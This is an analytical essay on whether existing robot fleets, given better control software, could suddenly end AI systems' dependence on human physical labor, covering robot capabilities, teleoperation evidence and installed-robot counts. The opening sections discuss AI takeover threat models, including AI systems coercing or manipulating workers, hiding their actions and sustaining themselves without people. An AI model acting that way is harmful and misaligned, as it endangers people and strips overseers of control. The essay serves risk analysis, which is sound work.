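# Robotics hardware overhang: how a software advance could suddenly end AI's dependence on human physical labor

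## What a robotics hardware overhang is and why it matters

A robotics hardware overhang exists when factories, warehouses and other sites already have many physically capable robots, but nobody has software good enough to use them fully. One software advance could then quickly turn those robots into labor, because the slow and expensive work of building and installing them would already be done. This matters to AI safety because AI systems still depend on people to build, power, supply and repair the machines they run on. A sudden supply of robot labor could weaken or end that dependence.

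Suppose a warehouse owns two hundred robot arms. Each arm follows a fixed script: move to these coordinates, close the gripper, lift, swing left, release. When a box arrives sideways, the gripper closes on air and a worker has to straighten the box. Overnight, the warehouse installs a new controller, the program that turns camera images and instructions into motor commands. The next day, a supervisor types "unload the mixed pallet and put anything damaged on the side table", and the arms do it with the same motors and grippers as before.

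Monday's arms were software-limited, meaning they could have done more useful work with a better controller. Some real robots are also software-limited. In 2024 Tesla showed its humanoid robot Optimus tending bar. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up*, the hardware was good enough for the job but the software was not, so Tesla apparently had people control the robots remotely, which is called teleoperation. Repairing a power station is much harder than pouring drinks, and a large part of the dispute is about how much of this harder work existing hardware could do with better software.

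### The physical-labor bottleneck

AI models run on chips in data centers, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. People replace failed servers and repair power lines. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from the funder Coefficient Giving, describes current AI systems as "bottlenecked by their need for human hands", however capable they are otherwise.

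Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines the end of this bottleneck in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026). The definition covers AI systems, their chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. Together these form a self-sufficient AI population if the AI systems could still "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human suddenly died.

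Just to stay switched on without human labor, AI systems would have to operate swarms of robots that maintain, repair and eventually replace power plants and data centers. To grow, they could at first fit extra copies onto the same chips by making their own code more efficient, but Cotra expects those efficiency gains to run out. They would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines, and construct buildings and power sources to house and run the new chips. Over a longer period, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with the pollution from their own industry.

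Cotra's definition depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI system might be able to run a power plant through robots while people still run it themselves. If everyone then died, the system might struggle to build and place the robots it needed before the grid failed. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment a strength of the definition because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations as soon as they can. An overhang would matter most in moving from ability to deployment, because if suitable robots were already in the plant, the system could start running it without waiting for more to be built.

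Cotra ties the milestone to human extinction because AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would be destroying their own support. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, reached a similar condition, although his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team then examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* reports their finding that an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to win human help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people to support it. The last requirement follows from how scattered and adaptable humans are. Survivors would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to keep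 acting after the society that maintained it had begun to collapse.

The Coefficient Giving note overstates how much an AI takeover depends on self-sufficiency. It credits Cotra with the view that self-sufficiency is a prerequisite for any durable takeover, but in her post she thinks it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world and hold it firmly while people still did key physical jobs. She adds that the systems might reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed. The note argues that an AI that compromises the people who maintain it undermines its own survival. That gives such an AI a good reason to keep those people alive and working, but it could force them to do the work.

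The number of people AI systems still need may matter well before it reaches zero. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss milestones short of full self-sufficiency. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, expects self-sufficiency decades later than Cotra does. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the AI population. She argues that once the figure falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors becomes a serious part of the threat. On that view, robots can change the risk without taking over every task. Robots are also not the only way to end AI's dependence on human labor, and counting them would not give warning of every route. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that very capable AI could direct laboratory work toward tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

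### Where the idea comes from

The word "overhang" entered this debate through an argument about computers. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a popular forecast that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060, because cheap computers will exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades and software of human ability will follow within about two decades more. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their conference talk, identifies the step from hardware to software as the weak one. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Progress may have depended on rare insights and slow experiments that had to come one after another, in which case ten thousand researchers working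 for one year would probably not beat a thousand working for ten.

Shulman and Sandberg compared what would happen if hardware or software were the constraint on human-level AI. If hardware is the constraint, the first human-level AI will run near the limit of what its developers can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies. Any runaway improvement of AI by AI can then go only as fast as new hardware arrives. If software is the constraint, hardware keeps getting cheaper for years after it is good enough. When the missing insight comes, its discoverers can run many copies at once, or faster and larger versions. In this case the transition comes later but more abruptly, and it is harder to predict because its timing depends on an insight rather than on hardware prices.

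If the price of computing halves every $D$ years, and the software arrives $L$ years after the hardware for one copy became affordable, the budget that would once have run one copy now runs $2^{L/D}$ copies. With a halving time of two years and a delay of twenty years, it runs 1,024 copies.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them arrives, so owners can divert it to that use at once. If the software instead arrives while suitable hardware is still expensive, powerful systems stay rare for a time. Diversion, in which machines bought for one purpose turn out to suit another, is the part of the definition that applies best to robots.

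Critics question why spare hardware would accumulate. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a reply to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, objects that the developers of any promising AI would already be using about as much hardware as they could get, and that an overhang would mean researchers were passing up available gains. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group discussion of the same book, raises a similar doubt, that overhangs are one-off events and developers will probably have used them up before AI reaches human level. One participant replied that weaker systems might be unable to use the resource until they reached some threshold, but conceded that the threshold would need explaining. In robotics, the equivalent objection is that no firm buys an arm it cannot use. This objection is weaker where a robot earns back its cost on scripted work and is physically capable of more.

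The computing industry has since gone through something close to an overhang. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and the same chips suited the arithmetic of language models. Chip factories could also switch production from other chips to these. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. By May 2026 demand exceeded supply, and rental prices for four-year-old AI chips, which had been falling, were rising steeply. This supports the general idea, but much of what AI companies drew on was the capacity to make chips, which took years to use. The warehouse story requires machines that are already in place and change overnight. Evidence from outside computing is also thin. One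 contributor to *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* found an apparent case in naval tonnage for the United States between the world wars, but not for most other great powers.

Researchers disagree about what the term means. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that the author's friends gave different answers when asked. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls that meaning useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim is meaningful only for a given level of software. It prefers to use the term to mean that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses the word in nearly that sense, for the jump that might follow if a government capped training and later lifted the cap. The meaning that applies to robots is the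 one Sandberg used in 2010, that the machines already exist but the program to run on them does not. This has little to do with scaling up training runs.

The claim that robots could do more with better software is also too vague to be of much use until someone specifies the software. A workable benchmark is what a practiced human can do when operating the same robot by remote control, using only that robot's sensors. Better software could plausibly enable the robot to do any task that the human operator can do but its current control software can't.

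### The argument in six premises

Stated in full, the robotics version needs six things to be true.

1. Existing robot bodies could do much more useful work under a better controller.
2. Such robots are numerous. The installed base, meaning all robots of a given kind in working order, is large.
3. One software advance suits many of them. This requires transfer, the ability of a controller to work on new objects, places, tasks or robot bodies with little retraining.
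4. The software can reach them. Either the owner or maker sends it through a network as an over-the-air update, with no visit by a technician, or a distant system sends live commands. In both cases the robot needs the sensors and computing to act on what it receives.
5. The resulting labor is enough to matter for building, powering, supplying and repairing the infrastructure of AI.
6. All this happens faster than companies and governments can notice and respond.

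Each premise can fail while the others hold. Current robot bodies, for example, may not be good enough. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares the human hand, which has around 17,000 touch receptors, with two robot hands that have 17 and 94 tactile sensors. It concludes that better control of current hardware would let robots do some valuable tasks but not all human work. Robot makers, who have products to sell, disagree about hardware. Boston Dynamics' *Trends in Robotics* describes the hardware of its humanoid Atlas as already capable of complex factory work, while Agility Robotics' *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware* rejects the forecast that robot bodies will become a commodity and that software will define the machine.

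Even if existing robots are physically capable of the work, a software advance might not suddenly end AI's dependence on human labor. The new controller might still need weeks of adjustment for every model of arm, which would turn one advance into hundreds of engineering projects. A robot without a network connection would need a technician to update it by cable, so the change would still depend on human labor. The robots would also have to be the right kind, since ten million floor cleaners with better software could not keep a power station running. And if all these conditions were met but the change took ten years, governments would have time to prepare, which is a much easier problem than a sudden change.

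The premises about bodies, numbers, transfer and access must also hold for the same machines. The most capable robots could be rare prototypes, the most numerous could be simple, and the best connected could be household gadgets. Each premise that holds for only some robots further reduces the number that a software advance could affect. If a new controller works on one in ten of a million robots, and one in ten of those can receive it over the network, ten thousand robots get it on the day of release.

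### Where robots differ from computers

The comparison with computing hides some of these difficulties, because robots are less interchangeable than computers. Any general-purpose computer with enough memory can run any program, and a slow one only takes longer. A robot's body limits what it can do, whatever software it runs. The Shadow dexterous hand, one of the most sophisticated on the market, has a payload of four kilograms, according to Inference Magazine, and a better controller wouldn't increase it. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. But refitting those machines would be slow and would itself require physical labor.

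Software can also be copied much faster than robots can be built. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) points out that a newly trained AI system can run as millions of copies in parallel, whereas perfect humanoid robots would take years to produce in the millions even after engineers had developed them. A hardware overhang would avoid that delay, but only for robots that already exist. Once all the suitable ones have the new software, further growth depends on factories again.

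Robots also wear out. A four-year-old AI chip can still be rented out, at a rising price, but Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow grinds down and it has to go back to the factory. He doubts that such a robot could cover its costs. A human body, with food and rest, works for decades. Better software would probably make the problem worse at first, because a robot that can do more jobs will run for more hours and break sooner. Humans will initially do the repairs, and the labor spent on upkeep has to be subtracted from the labor the robots provide to get the net gain.

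Robots also have to be where the work is. A data center can take over a computation from another continent in a fraction of a second, but a robot arm on a factory floor in Germany cannot work anywhere else. Lee's example is a mine in Chile. If the AI industry needs its ore, a person or machine able to do the job has to be at that mine. The same is true of telephone poles, logging sites and the crawl spaces where technicians connect fiber-optic cable. The worldwide number of capable robots can therefore seem sufficient even if there are none at the mine.

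## What existing robot bodies could do with better control

A software update can replace a robot's controller but not its motors, gears, gripper, cameras or touch sensors. Those parts all count as the body here, because if one of them makes the robot fail, someone has to install a better one. The benchmark for what a body can do is still what a practiced person can make it do by remote control.

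### The teleoperation test

Suppose a robot can pack boxes on its own but can't fold a towel. An operator in another room, using hand controllers and the robot's camera images, practices for a few hours and then tries to fold the towel with the robot. If the operator succeeds, the robot's motors, gripper and cameras are good enough for folding towels. The robot's failure on its own is then a software problem, because the operator added only better commands.

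When a remote operator controls a robot to test what its body can do, the operator must be in another room and rely on the robot's cameras. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes training sessions in which the operators can see the robot and the objects directly. An operator standing beside the table may see folds in a cloth that the cameras miss, so a successful trial can make the body look more capable than it is.

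In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Russ Tedrake of MIT says current robot hardware is "incredibly capable" when a human brain controls it. He thinks people who blame the hardware are making excuses.

One participant in *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, imagines a cheap program that could operate a robot just as well as an ordinary person with the same hours of practice, the same sensors and the same common sense. The participant expects that making such robots would immediately become "wildly profitable" and that billions of them would exist within a few years. As evidence, the participant points out that teleoperated robots already fold sheets, move boxes and get around cluttered rooms, and that they are not very expensive compared with human salaries.

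Factories would still have to build those billions of robots, so only the forecast's claim that the bodies are already good enough concerns an overhang. The participant's examples all involve light work.

Others in the thread blame cost. One says that affordable robots are fragile, slow and rigid, and another says that people are still much cheaper for many jobs. One reply is that poor control itself raises costs, because engineers compensate for it with better sensors, custom grippers and carefully controlled surroundings. Steve Byrnes, commenting on the Spectech Newsletter, suggests looking at the prices of teleoperated robots, since makers of autonomous robots spread the high cost of algorithms over few machines. The cost objection is weaker for robots that already exist, because the owner has already paid for the arm and only has to weigh the cost of running it against the value of the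 extra work.

The thread also contains a good reason to test robots on individual tasks rather than whole jobs. One participant argues that a robot janitor is very hard to build, but that separate machines could mop the floor, stack the chairs and change the light bulbs. A robot that fails as a janitor might still be able to do half of a janitor's tasks.

### Why a failed trial proves little

A successful teleoperation trial shows that the robot's body can do the task. The robot, the operator or the equipment between them could cause a failure, so these trials give a lower bound on what the body can do.

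*DexDirect* (2026) shows that a robot can seem unable to do a task because of the equipment used to operate it. Participants spent equal time operating a robot hand with each of three systems, on tasks such as unplugging a USB stick, erasing a whiteboard and typing on a keyboard. They produced 481 successful demonstrations with DexDirect, in which the operator guides the robot's arm directly, compared with 151 with TeleDex and 28 with AnyTeleop. They typed successfully in 71 percent of attempts with DexDirect and never with AnyTeleop. A delay in the robot's response made it hard to press a key and release it quickly.

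DexDirect is also an imperfect test of the robot's body, because the person guiding the arm may supply some of the force and physical feedback that a remote controller would have to get from the robot. But TeleDex users also managed to type, though they took 2.7 times as long.

Brooks quotes Benjie Holson, a roboticist he works with, on the usual handicaps of people who operate robots remotely. Operators have no good standard way to feel the forces at the robot's wrist, can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them, and have no sense of touch. Holson guesses from videos that they are precise to within one to three centimeters. Software running on the robot might escape some of these limits, because it could read every joint sensor at once and would not have to work through a headset or joystick.

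### Speed, force and strength

A remote operator who succeeds at a task may still be very slow. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people picked up a pen in 7 seconds with their own hands and in 31 seconds with the best remote-control method. Both succeeded in all 40 attempts. Folding a towel took 157 seconds with the best method and 234 with virtual-reality controls, so the equipment accounts for part of the delay here too.

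Lack of practice also accounts for some of the gap between manual and remote operation. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) had people move an eye-surgery instrument by hand and by remote control. On the fourth trial, the median time was 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds by remote control. The gap had been shrinking by about 27 seconds per trial, which suggests that the operators were still learning. However, the instrument's tip moved at about a quarter of its manual speed under remote control, and practice did not detectably change that.

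These delays help explain why very few companies hire people around the world to drive robots for low pay, which would otherwise suggest that robot bodies are less capable than the test implies. If the robots work at a third of normal speed, a company needs three robots and three operators to replace one worker. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that remote control has been worthwhile only where a person could not be present. People have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles. A good AI controller would save the operators' wages but would not necessarily make the robots faster.

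What existing robots could do with better control depends on how much of their slowness comes from the body. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, compares the problem in Quanta Magazine to moving a chair with a car. The driver can control where the chair goes only by creeping forward. Robot arms are heavier and stiffer than human arms, so a small error in position at high speed produces a large force. This is part of why Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas moves quickly when it touches only the floor but slowly when it grasps auto parts.

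Engineers have had a remedy for more than 40 years, which is to program the arm to behave as though it had a spring and a shock absorber attached. When the robot writes on a whiteboard, the imaginary spring is soft toward the board to protect the pen and stiff along the surface to keep the letters straight. The classical version needs detailed knowledge of the robot and the task, and newer learned controllers mostly control position instead. Scott Kuindersma, who recently left Boston Dynamics, thinks any useful autonomous humanoid will need more than position control.

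Whether an update can add force control depends on the robot. Some robots have force sensors in their joints. Others have motors whose electric current is nearly proportional to the force they exert, so the motor works as a sensor. Software can't add either to a stiff arm that lacks both. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics argues more broadly that any controller can act on the world only through the robot's joints, with their friction, inertia and springiness. He writes that industrial robots already follow precise paths better than people do, but that people remain much better at assembly and other work that needs a soft touch. He doesn't expect software alone to close that gap. Hurst holds equity in a company that sells robot bodies, but his argument is sound, and it applies especially to older factory arms. He could be right about much of the existing hardware even if Tedrake is right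 about the best of it.

Strength is a simpler limit. According to Inference Magazine, the average man's grip is strong enough to lift 20 kilograms in each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 has a payload of 9 kilograms. The magazine also lists weaknesses of electric motors, including slow reactions and poor performance at small sizes, and describes British government research into artificial muscles. The experts in Quanta Magazine mostly want better touch sensors and lighter, springier hands, and none of them thinks artificial muscles are necessary. Either way, the improvements would come in new robots. A short demonstration also doesn't show whether a gripper that can fold one towel would survive the wear of a year of shifts.

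### When the operator is an AI

A reader of Inference Magazine replied that people learn to use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours, so a highly intelligent AI should be able to do the same without years of research on robot algorithms. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) have begun to test this in *Claude plays robotics* by giving general language models control of several robots, mostly in simulation. When the models moved a simulated arm directly, the best of them completed 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. A controller trained specifically to turn camera images and instructions into arm movements did far better with the same arm, so most of the models' failures were due to poor control.

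Their experiments also show that being "as good as a human operator" includes being as fast as one. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models managed only 0.2 to 0.4, so the experiments paused the simulation while the models generated commands. Slow control is less of a problem for a fixed arm because it doesn't fall over between commands.

In September 2026, two months after those results, Phillip Isola wrote in *Robot-Use Agents* that the old limits were "starting to melt away" with newer models. He still considered robots controlled by language models far less capable than robots with dedicated software.

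### How much of the work needs hands

Folding laundry is very different from keeping a power plant running. Judging the first premise requires a list of the work that AI's physical infrastructure needs. Binder comes close to providing one in a series on an "industrial explosion", which he discussed in an interview with Forethought.

He starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He replaces the human labor in them with chips and robots, then works out what an economy would contain if it made only what it needed to grow. Most services and consumer goods disappear, so robots wouldn't need to wait tables or look after babies. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers remain. He then uses O*NET, a US database of occupations, to break the remaining jobs into activities, and weights each activity by the number of people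 who do it.

| Kind of task | Share of the labor | What could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | More than half | AI without a body |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | The same machines, with sensors and AI control |
| Reading instruments, measuring, inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a small robot that carries them |
| Work that needs movement and dexterity | 33% | Robot bodies |

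Assuming that AI can already do essentially all remote work, two thirds of the labor needs no hands. But a software update would not automate all of that labor, because the 14 percent in the middle of the table also requires machines with sensors and electronic controls. Someone would have to mount cameras on an excavator that has none, or install electronic gauges in a plant where workers read dials.

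Factory work makes up half of the manual third, outdoor field work 32 percent, and maintenance and repair 18 percent. Binder is most confident about factories. Industrial arms are already stronger and more precise than human arms, but engineers have to plan every motion in advance, and this integration work costs several times as much as the arm. An AI that could see what was happening would need much less planning. If a process worked 99.9 percent of the time, the AI could handle the remaining cases as they came up.

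For packing odd shapes or fitting parts together, he relies on recordings of people teleoperating general-purpose grippers, a large-scale version of the teleoperation test. The recordings cover plenty of light work at tables and in homes, but very little work with tools or heavy force. He is not sure whether the hardware or the researchers' interests explain that gap. The gap may not matter much in a factory, because automatic screwdrivers, taping heads and welders can do the skilled part while a robot feeds them. Wire bundles are an exception, because no machine routes them from end to end.

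He has much less evidence for his verdict on construction. Excavators, cranes and concrete pumps already do the heavy work, and the remaining manual work, such as tying steel bars and bolting beams, is coarse. He thinks engineers could build robots for it, perhaps by putting arms on the lifts that now carry workers up. But he concedes that no such robot is for sale and that he has not graded the tasks one by one. Because his argument relies on machines that someone could build, it gives little support to the claim that a hardware overhang exists.

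Repair is harder still, because breakdowns are irregular and the faulty part is often in a cramped place. He considers humanoids for this work because they can go where a human technician goes. A remote operator has used NEO, a humanoid made by 1X, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry, but he has seen no comparable demonstrations with power tools or digging. He is still fairly optimistic that roughly humanoid bodies could do most repair work, because he thinks making them stronger and more rugged is ordinary engineering. He guesses that a few percent of all tasks could not be automated if automation had to happen today.

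That estimate concerns whether people would know which machines to build once AI was intelligent enough to run them, not what today's robots could do. Binder states that there are nowhere near enough robots to automate current production. His analysis makes a good case that existing bodies could do factory work with better control, but a weak case for construction. The case for repair falls in between. Repair is only about 6 percent of the labor, but AI systems that can't repair their power plants still need people.

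### Bad bodies or bad brains

In their conversation about self-sufficient AI, Cotra and Lee disagree over whether today's humanoids are of little use because of their bodies or their brains. Cotra leans toward brains, which she thinks were also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. If she is right, many usable robots may already exist when AI systems become good enough to operate them.

Lee doubts that existing robot bodies are good enough. He says dancing looks impressive but is fairly easy for a robot, while picking something up without crushing it is hard because it takes the right amount of force. He also suspects that the human hand may always have some advantages over steel and plastic, just as birds can land on a branch and aircraft can't. Cotra treats this as an open question and would like to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. The answer would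 show whether good hands are missing because they are unprofitable or because nobody knows how to make them. Either way, the robots already installed would still have their current hands.

Brooks makes the most detailed case against current robot hands. He founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of factory robots, and he now builds wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment. He writes that two-fingered grippers from the 1960s are still the standard robot hand because nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry.

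Brooks also argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch. Each fingertip has about 1,000 of the hand's 17,000 touch receptors. Some detect gentle pressure, and others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numb from an anesthetic, and she drops and fumbles matches and takes four times as long.

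Brooks also doubts that companies can solve the problem by training robots on videos of human hands. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to record them in a form that kept what people needed to understand them. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, so he expects robots that learn from video alone to miss much of what makes hands skillful.

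If a gripper has no touch sensors, a software update can't give it a sense of touch. But if it has usable sensors and nobody has collected good training data for them, the robot is limited by its software, and the right data could suddenly improve it. Some tasks may require neither touch sensors nor touch data. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that her team was surprised by how far robots could get by learning positions alone, though she thinks all-purpose dexterity will very likely take more than that.

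A robotics researcher named Oliver, commenting on Brooks's essay, reads the match videos more hopefully. He points out that the woman had used touch all her life, yet found a way to manage without it in about 20 seconds. He expects that with practice she would do about as well as before. His own group has built soft robot hands that handle objects for long periods without sensors, because the material gives way where a stiff hand would need to measure and correct. Oliver still agrees with Brooks about humanoids.

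Binder points to split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. Amputees farm and weld with them, although the hooks have no sense of touch and are cruder than many robot hands. This is good evidence that a clever controller can do a lot with a simple gripper. It is weaker evidence about existing robots, because a stiff robot arm without force sensors can't detect resistance, while a person wearing a hook can still feel it in the shoulder. The woman with the matches could also still feel forces in her muscles.

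Another commenter mentions Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answers that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He gives the example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognizing several objects without seeing them, and pulling out the right one. He adds that many people without arms live well but could not do factory jobs unless someone restructured the work.

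Binder proposes restructuring the work. A robot doesn't need fingers to hold a drill if the drill is bolted to its arm. Designers can add pins that guide parts into place, and repair crews can swap a whole module and fix it later on a bench. Over ten years this could remove much of the need for dexterity, but as with Lee's bigger knobs, people would have to rebuild the equipment first. Brooks's argument still holds against the companies it was aimed at, which promise robots for unmodified workplaces.

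The replies refute any general claim that robots need human hands to be useful, but the body still limits robots in a narrower set of tasks. The clearest case is work by feel, where the hand blocks the view or the part is out of sight, since most grippers have almost no sense of touch. Another likely case is pushing hard in an awkward position. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing free, and a robot would also need something to brace against.

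Flexible cables are a less clear case. *eRLT* (2026) describes a robot trained to insert a ribbon cable into a motherboard, starting from 800 demonstrations by human operators. The operators had already done the job through a robot, so the body passes the teleoperation test for that cable. *Learning to Absorb Corrections* (2026) describes a robot that lays a cable through clips and, in about 70 percent of attempts, threads a needle. Handling short cables in plain view therefore looks mainly like a control problem. There is much less evidence for bundles of dozens of wires inside a machine, which are both flexible and hard to see.

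### A connector behind a panel

Suppose a robot has to plug an Ethernet cable into a port behind a metal panel in a server rack. Inserting the plug is hard even when the port is in the open. *RL Token* (2026) explains that the plug must be in the right position and at the right angle before a firm push, and a slight tilt or a hesitant push usually makes it catch on the housing.

With the panel off, a robot working alone tries to insert a plug, but the plug catches. A human operator then inserts it using the same arm, gripper and cameras. The failure was in the control, so a better controller could fix it.

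With the panel back in place, the robot's cameras can't see the port, and this time the operator fails too. The arm may not be the cause. To check, a technician can place a small camera behind the panel and let the operator try again. If the plug goes in, the arm and gripper were good enough and the robot lacked only a view. This is still a body failure, because no software update can install a camera, but it is cheap to repair.

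The next test removes the camera and shows the operator the forces that the robot's joints already measure. If the operator can now find the port by feel, the robot already had the necessary information, but the remote-control equipment had not passed it on. In that case the failure is a software problem, which a simple pass-or-fail test would misclassify as a hardware problem.

If neither change helps, the remaining possible causes are mechanical. The wrist may not fit through the gap, or the fingers may let the plug rotate when it touches the housing. Fixing the plug rigidly to the wrist would help tell these apart, because if the plug then goes in, the fingers were the problem. Successful attempts also need to be timed, since an operator who takes five minutes per cable has shown that the body can do the job, but not that it can work at a useful rate.

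## How many robots exist and why they are built before the software is ready

A robot that can plug in a cable behind a panel does little to end AI's dependence on human labor if only a few hundred exist. Most published robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The IFR represents robot makers, and its president, Jane Heffner, is also a vice president at one of them, Teradyne Robotics (Popa, 2026, *China installs 59% of new factory robots as EU installations fall 11%*). That is a reason to be cautious about its forecasts, but its counts of factory robots are more reliable because they follow a published method.

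### An inventory of machines

Factories operated five million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 of them that year, 59 percent in China.

IFR has a separate survey for service robots, which are roughly those that do something other than industrial production. According to its latest results, reprinted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), suppliers sold almost 250,000 robots for professional use and almost 34.2 million for consumers in 2025.

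These two counts leave out many machines. IFR does not classify drones or autonomous cars as robots, according to *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. VerWey also reports that Amazon has a million robots in its warehouses. For humanoids, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives more than twice IFR's figure for 2025.

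| Machines | Count and date | Source and what it counts | Grasps? | Moves about? | Senses its surroundings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, mostly arms | 5 million in operation, 2025 | International Federation of Robotics: estimated stock in factories | Yes, with a gripper | No | Barely; cameras are optional |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 sold in 2025 | LiveNews.co.nz: sales by 238 suppliers | Rarely | Mostly | Yes |
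| Warehouse robots | 1 million at Amazon, mid-2025 | VerWey: the company's own total | Only the arms | Only the mobile ones | Yes |
| Full-size humanoids | About 7,000 sold in 2025 | LiveNews.co.nz: taller than 140 cm, for professional use | Yes, with limited hands | Yes | Yes |
| Humanoids of all sizes | 16,000 installed in 2025 | Counterpoint Research: all uses, including research and shows | Some | Yes | Yes |
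| Consumer robots | Almost 34.2 million sold in 2025 | LiveNews.co.nz: mostly household robots | Almost never | Yes | Enough to avoid obstacles |
| Drones | No IFR count | VerWey: outside IFR's definition of a robot | Rarely | Yes | Yes, with cameras |
| Vehicles and heavy machines with electronic controls | No IFR count | VerWey: IFR leaves out autonomous cars | Some lift or dig | Yes | Depends on the model |

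Much of the table's information on abilities follows from VerWey's comparison of parts. A typical factory arm has six or seven precise motors and a position sensor in each joint, but almost no sensors for its surroundings. A mobile warehouse robot has laser scanners and cameras, but only two to four drive motors and sometimes a lift. A humanoid has at least 20 motors, depth cameras, force sensors in its main joints and some touch sensors in its hands. It costs $50,000 to $500,000, compared with $20,000 to $150,000 for an arm.

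The figures in the table can't be meaningfully added together, because the factory figure is a stock, most of the others are a single year's sales, and the categories overlap. The service figures are also too low by an unknown amount. The International Federation of Robotics (2025) invited more than 900 companies to the previous edition of its survey. The latest results cover 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry. It also strongly discourages comparisons between editions, because different companies answer each year. A survey of sales may miss Amazon's fleet altogether, since Amazon makes robots for its own use.

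### How IFR arrives at five million

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) estimates the number of robots in factories, about five million, by adding up the robots installed each year and subtracting old ones on a schedule. IFR (2017) assumed an average service life of 12 years, so a robot installed in 2013 would drop out of the total in 2025 whether or not it still worked.

The latest figures fit that method. Evertiq (2025) gives a stock of 4,664,000 robots for 2024, more than two million of them in China. Popa gives 603,000 installations for 2025, which would have raised the stock to about 5.27 million if no robots had been retired. IFR reports 9 percent growth, which implies a stock of about 5.08 million, so the calculation must have removed roughly 180,000 robots. That is a plausible number for installations in 2013, given that they had reached 254,000 by 2015.

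The five million figure therefore includes arms that owners scrapped early and leaves out any still running after 12 years. The error is probably modest. If robots lasted 15 years, the total would rise by about a tenth, because factories bought far fewer robots in the three added years.

The age of the installed robots may matter more than their exact number. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) gives about 542,000 industrial installations for 2024. Those and the 2025 installations make up less than a quarter of all installed robots. The other arms are at least two years old, and some are more than ten. Older arms are more likely to be stiff and lack force sensors, and new software can't make such arms gentle.

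### Seven thousand humanoids or twenty-two thousand

IFR's figure of about 7,000 humanoids for 2025 is well below other counts for that year. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted 16,000, and Fortune (2026) cites a count of more than 13,000 by the research firm Omdia. In the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipments, nearly four times as many as in the same period of 2025.

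Most of the remaining gap comes from what each organization counts. IFR includes only humanoids taller than 140 centimeters and meant for commercial or professional use beyond research and entertainment. It doesn't require legs, but it leaves out consumer and military models. Counterpoint includes small humanoids, which sell best. The Chinese companies AGIBOT and Unitree made 59 percent of the humanoids in Counterpoint's 2025 total, and their most popular small models, the X2 and the G1, are shorter than IFR's minimum. Leaving those out could account for most of the 9,000-robot difference.

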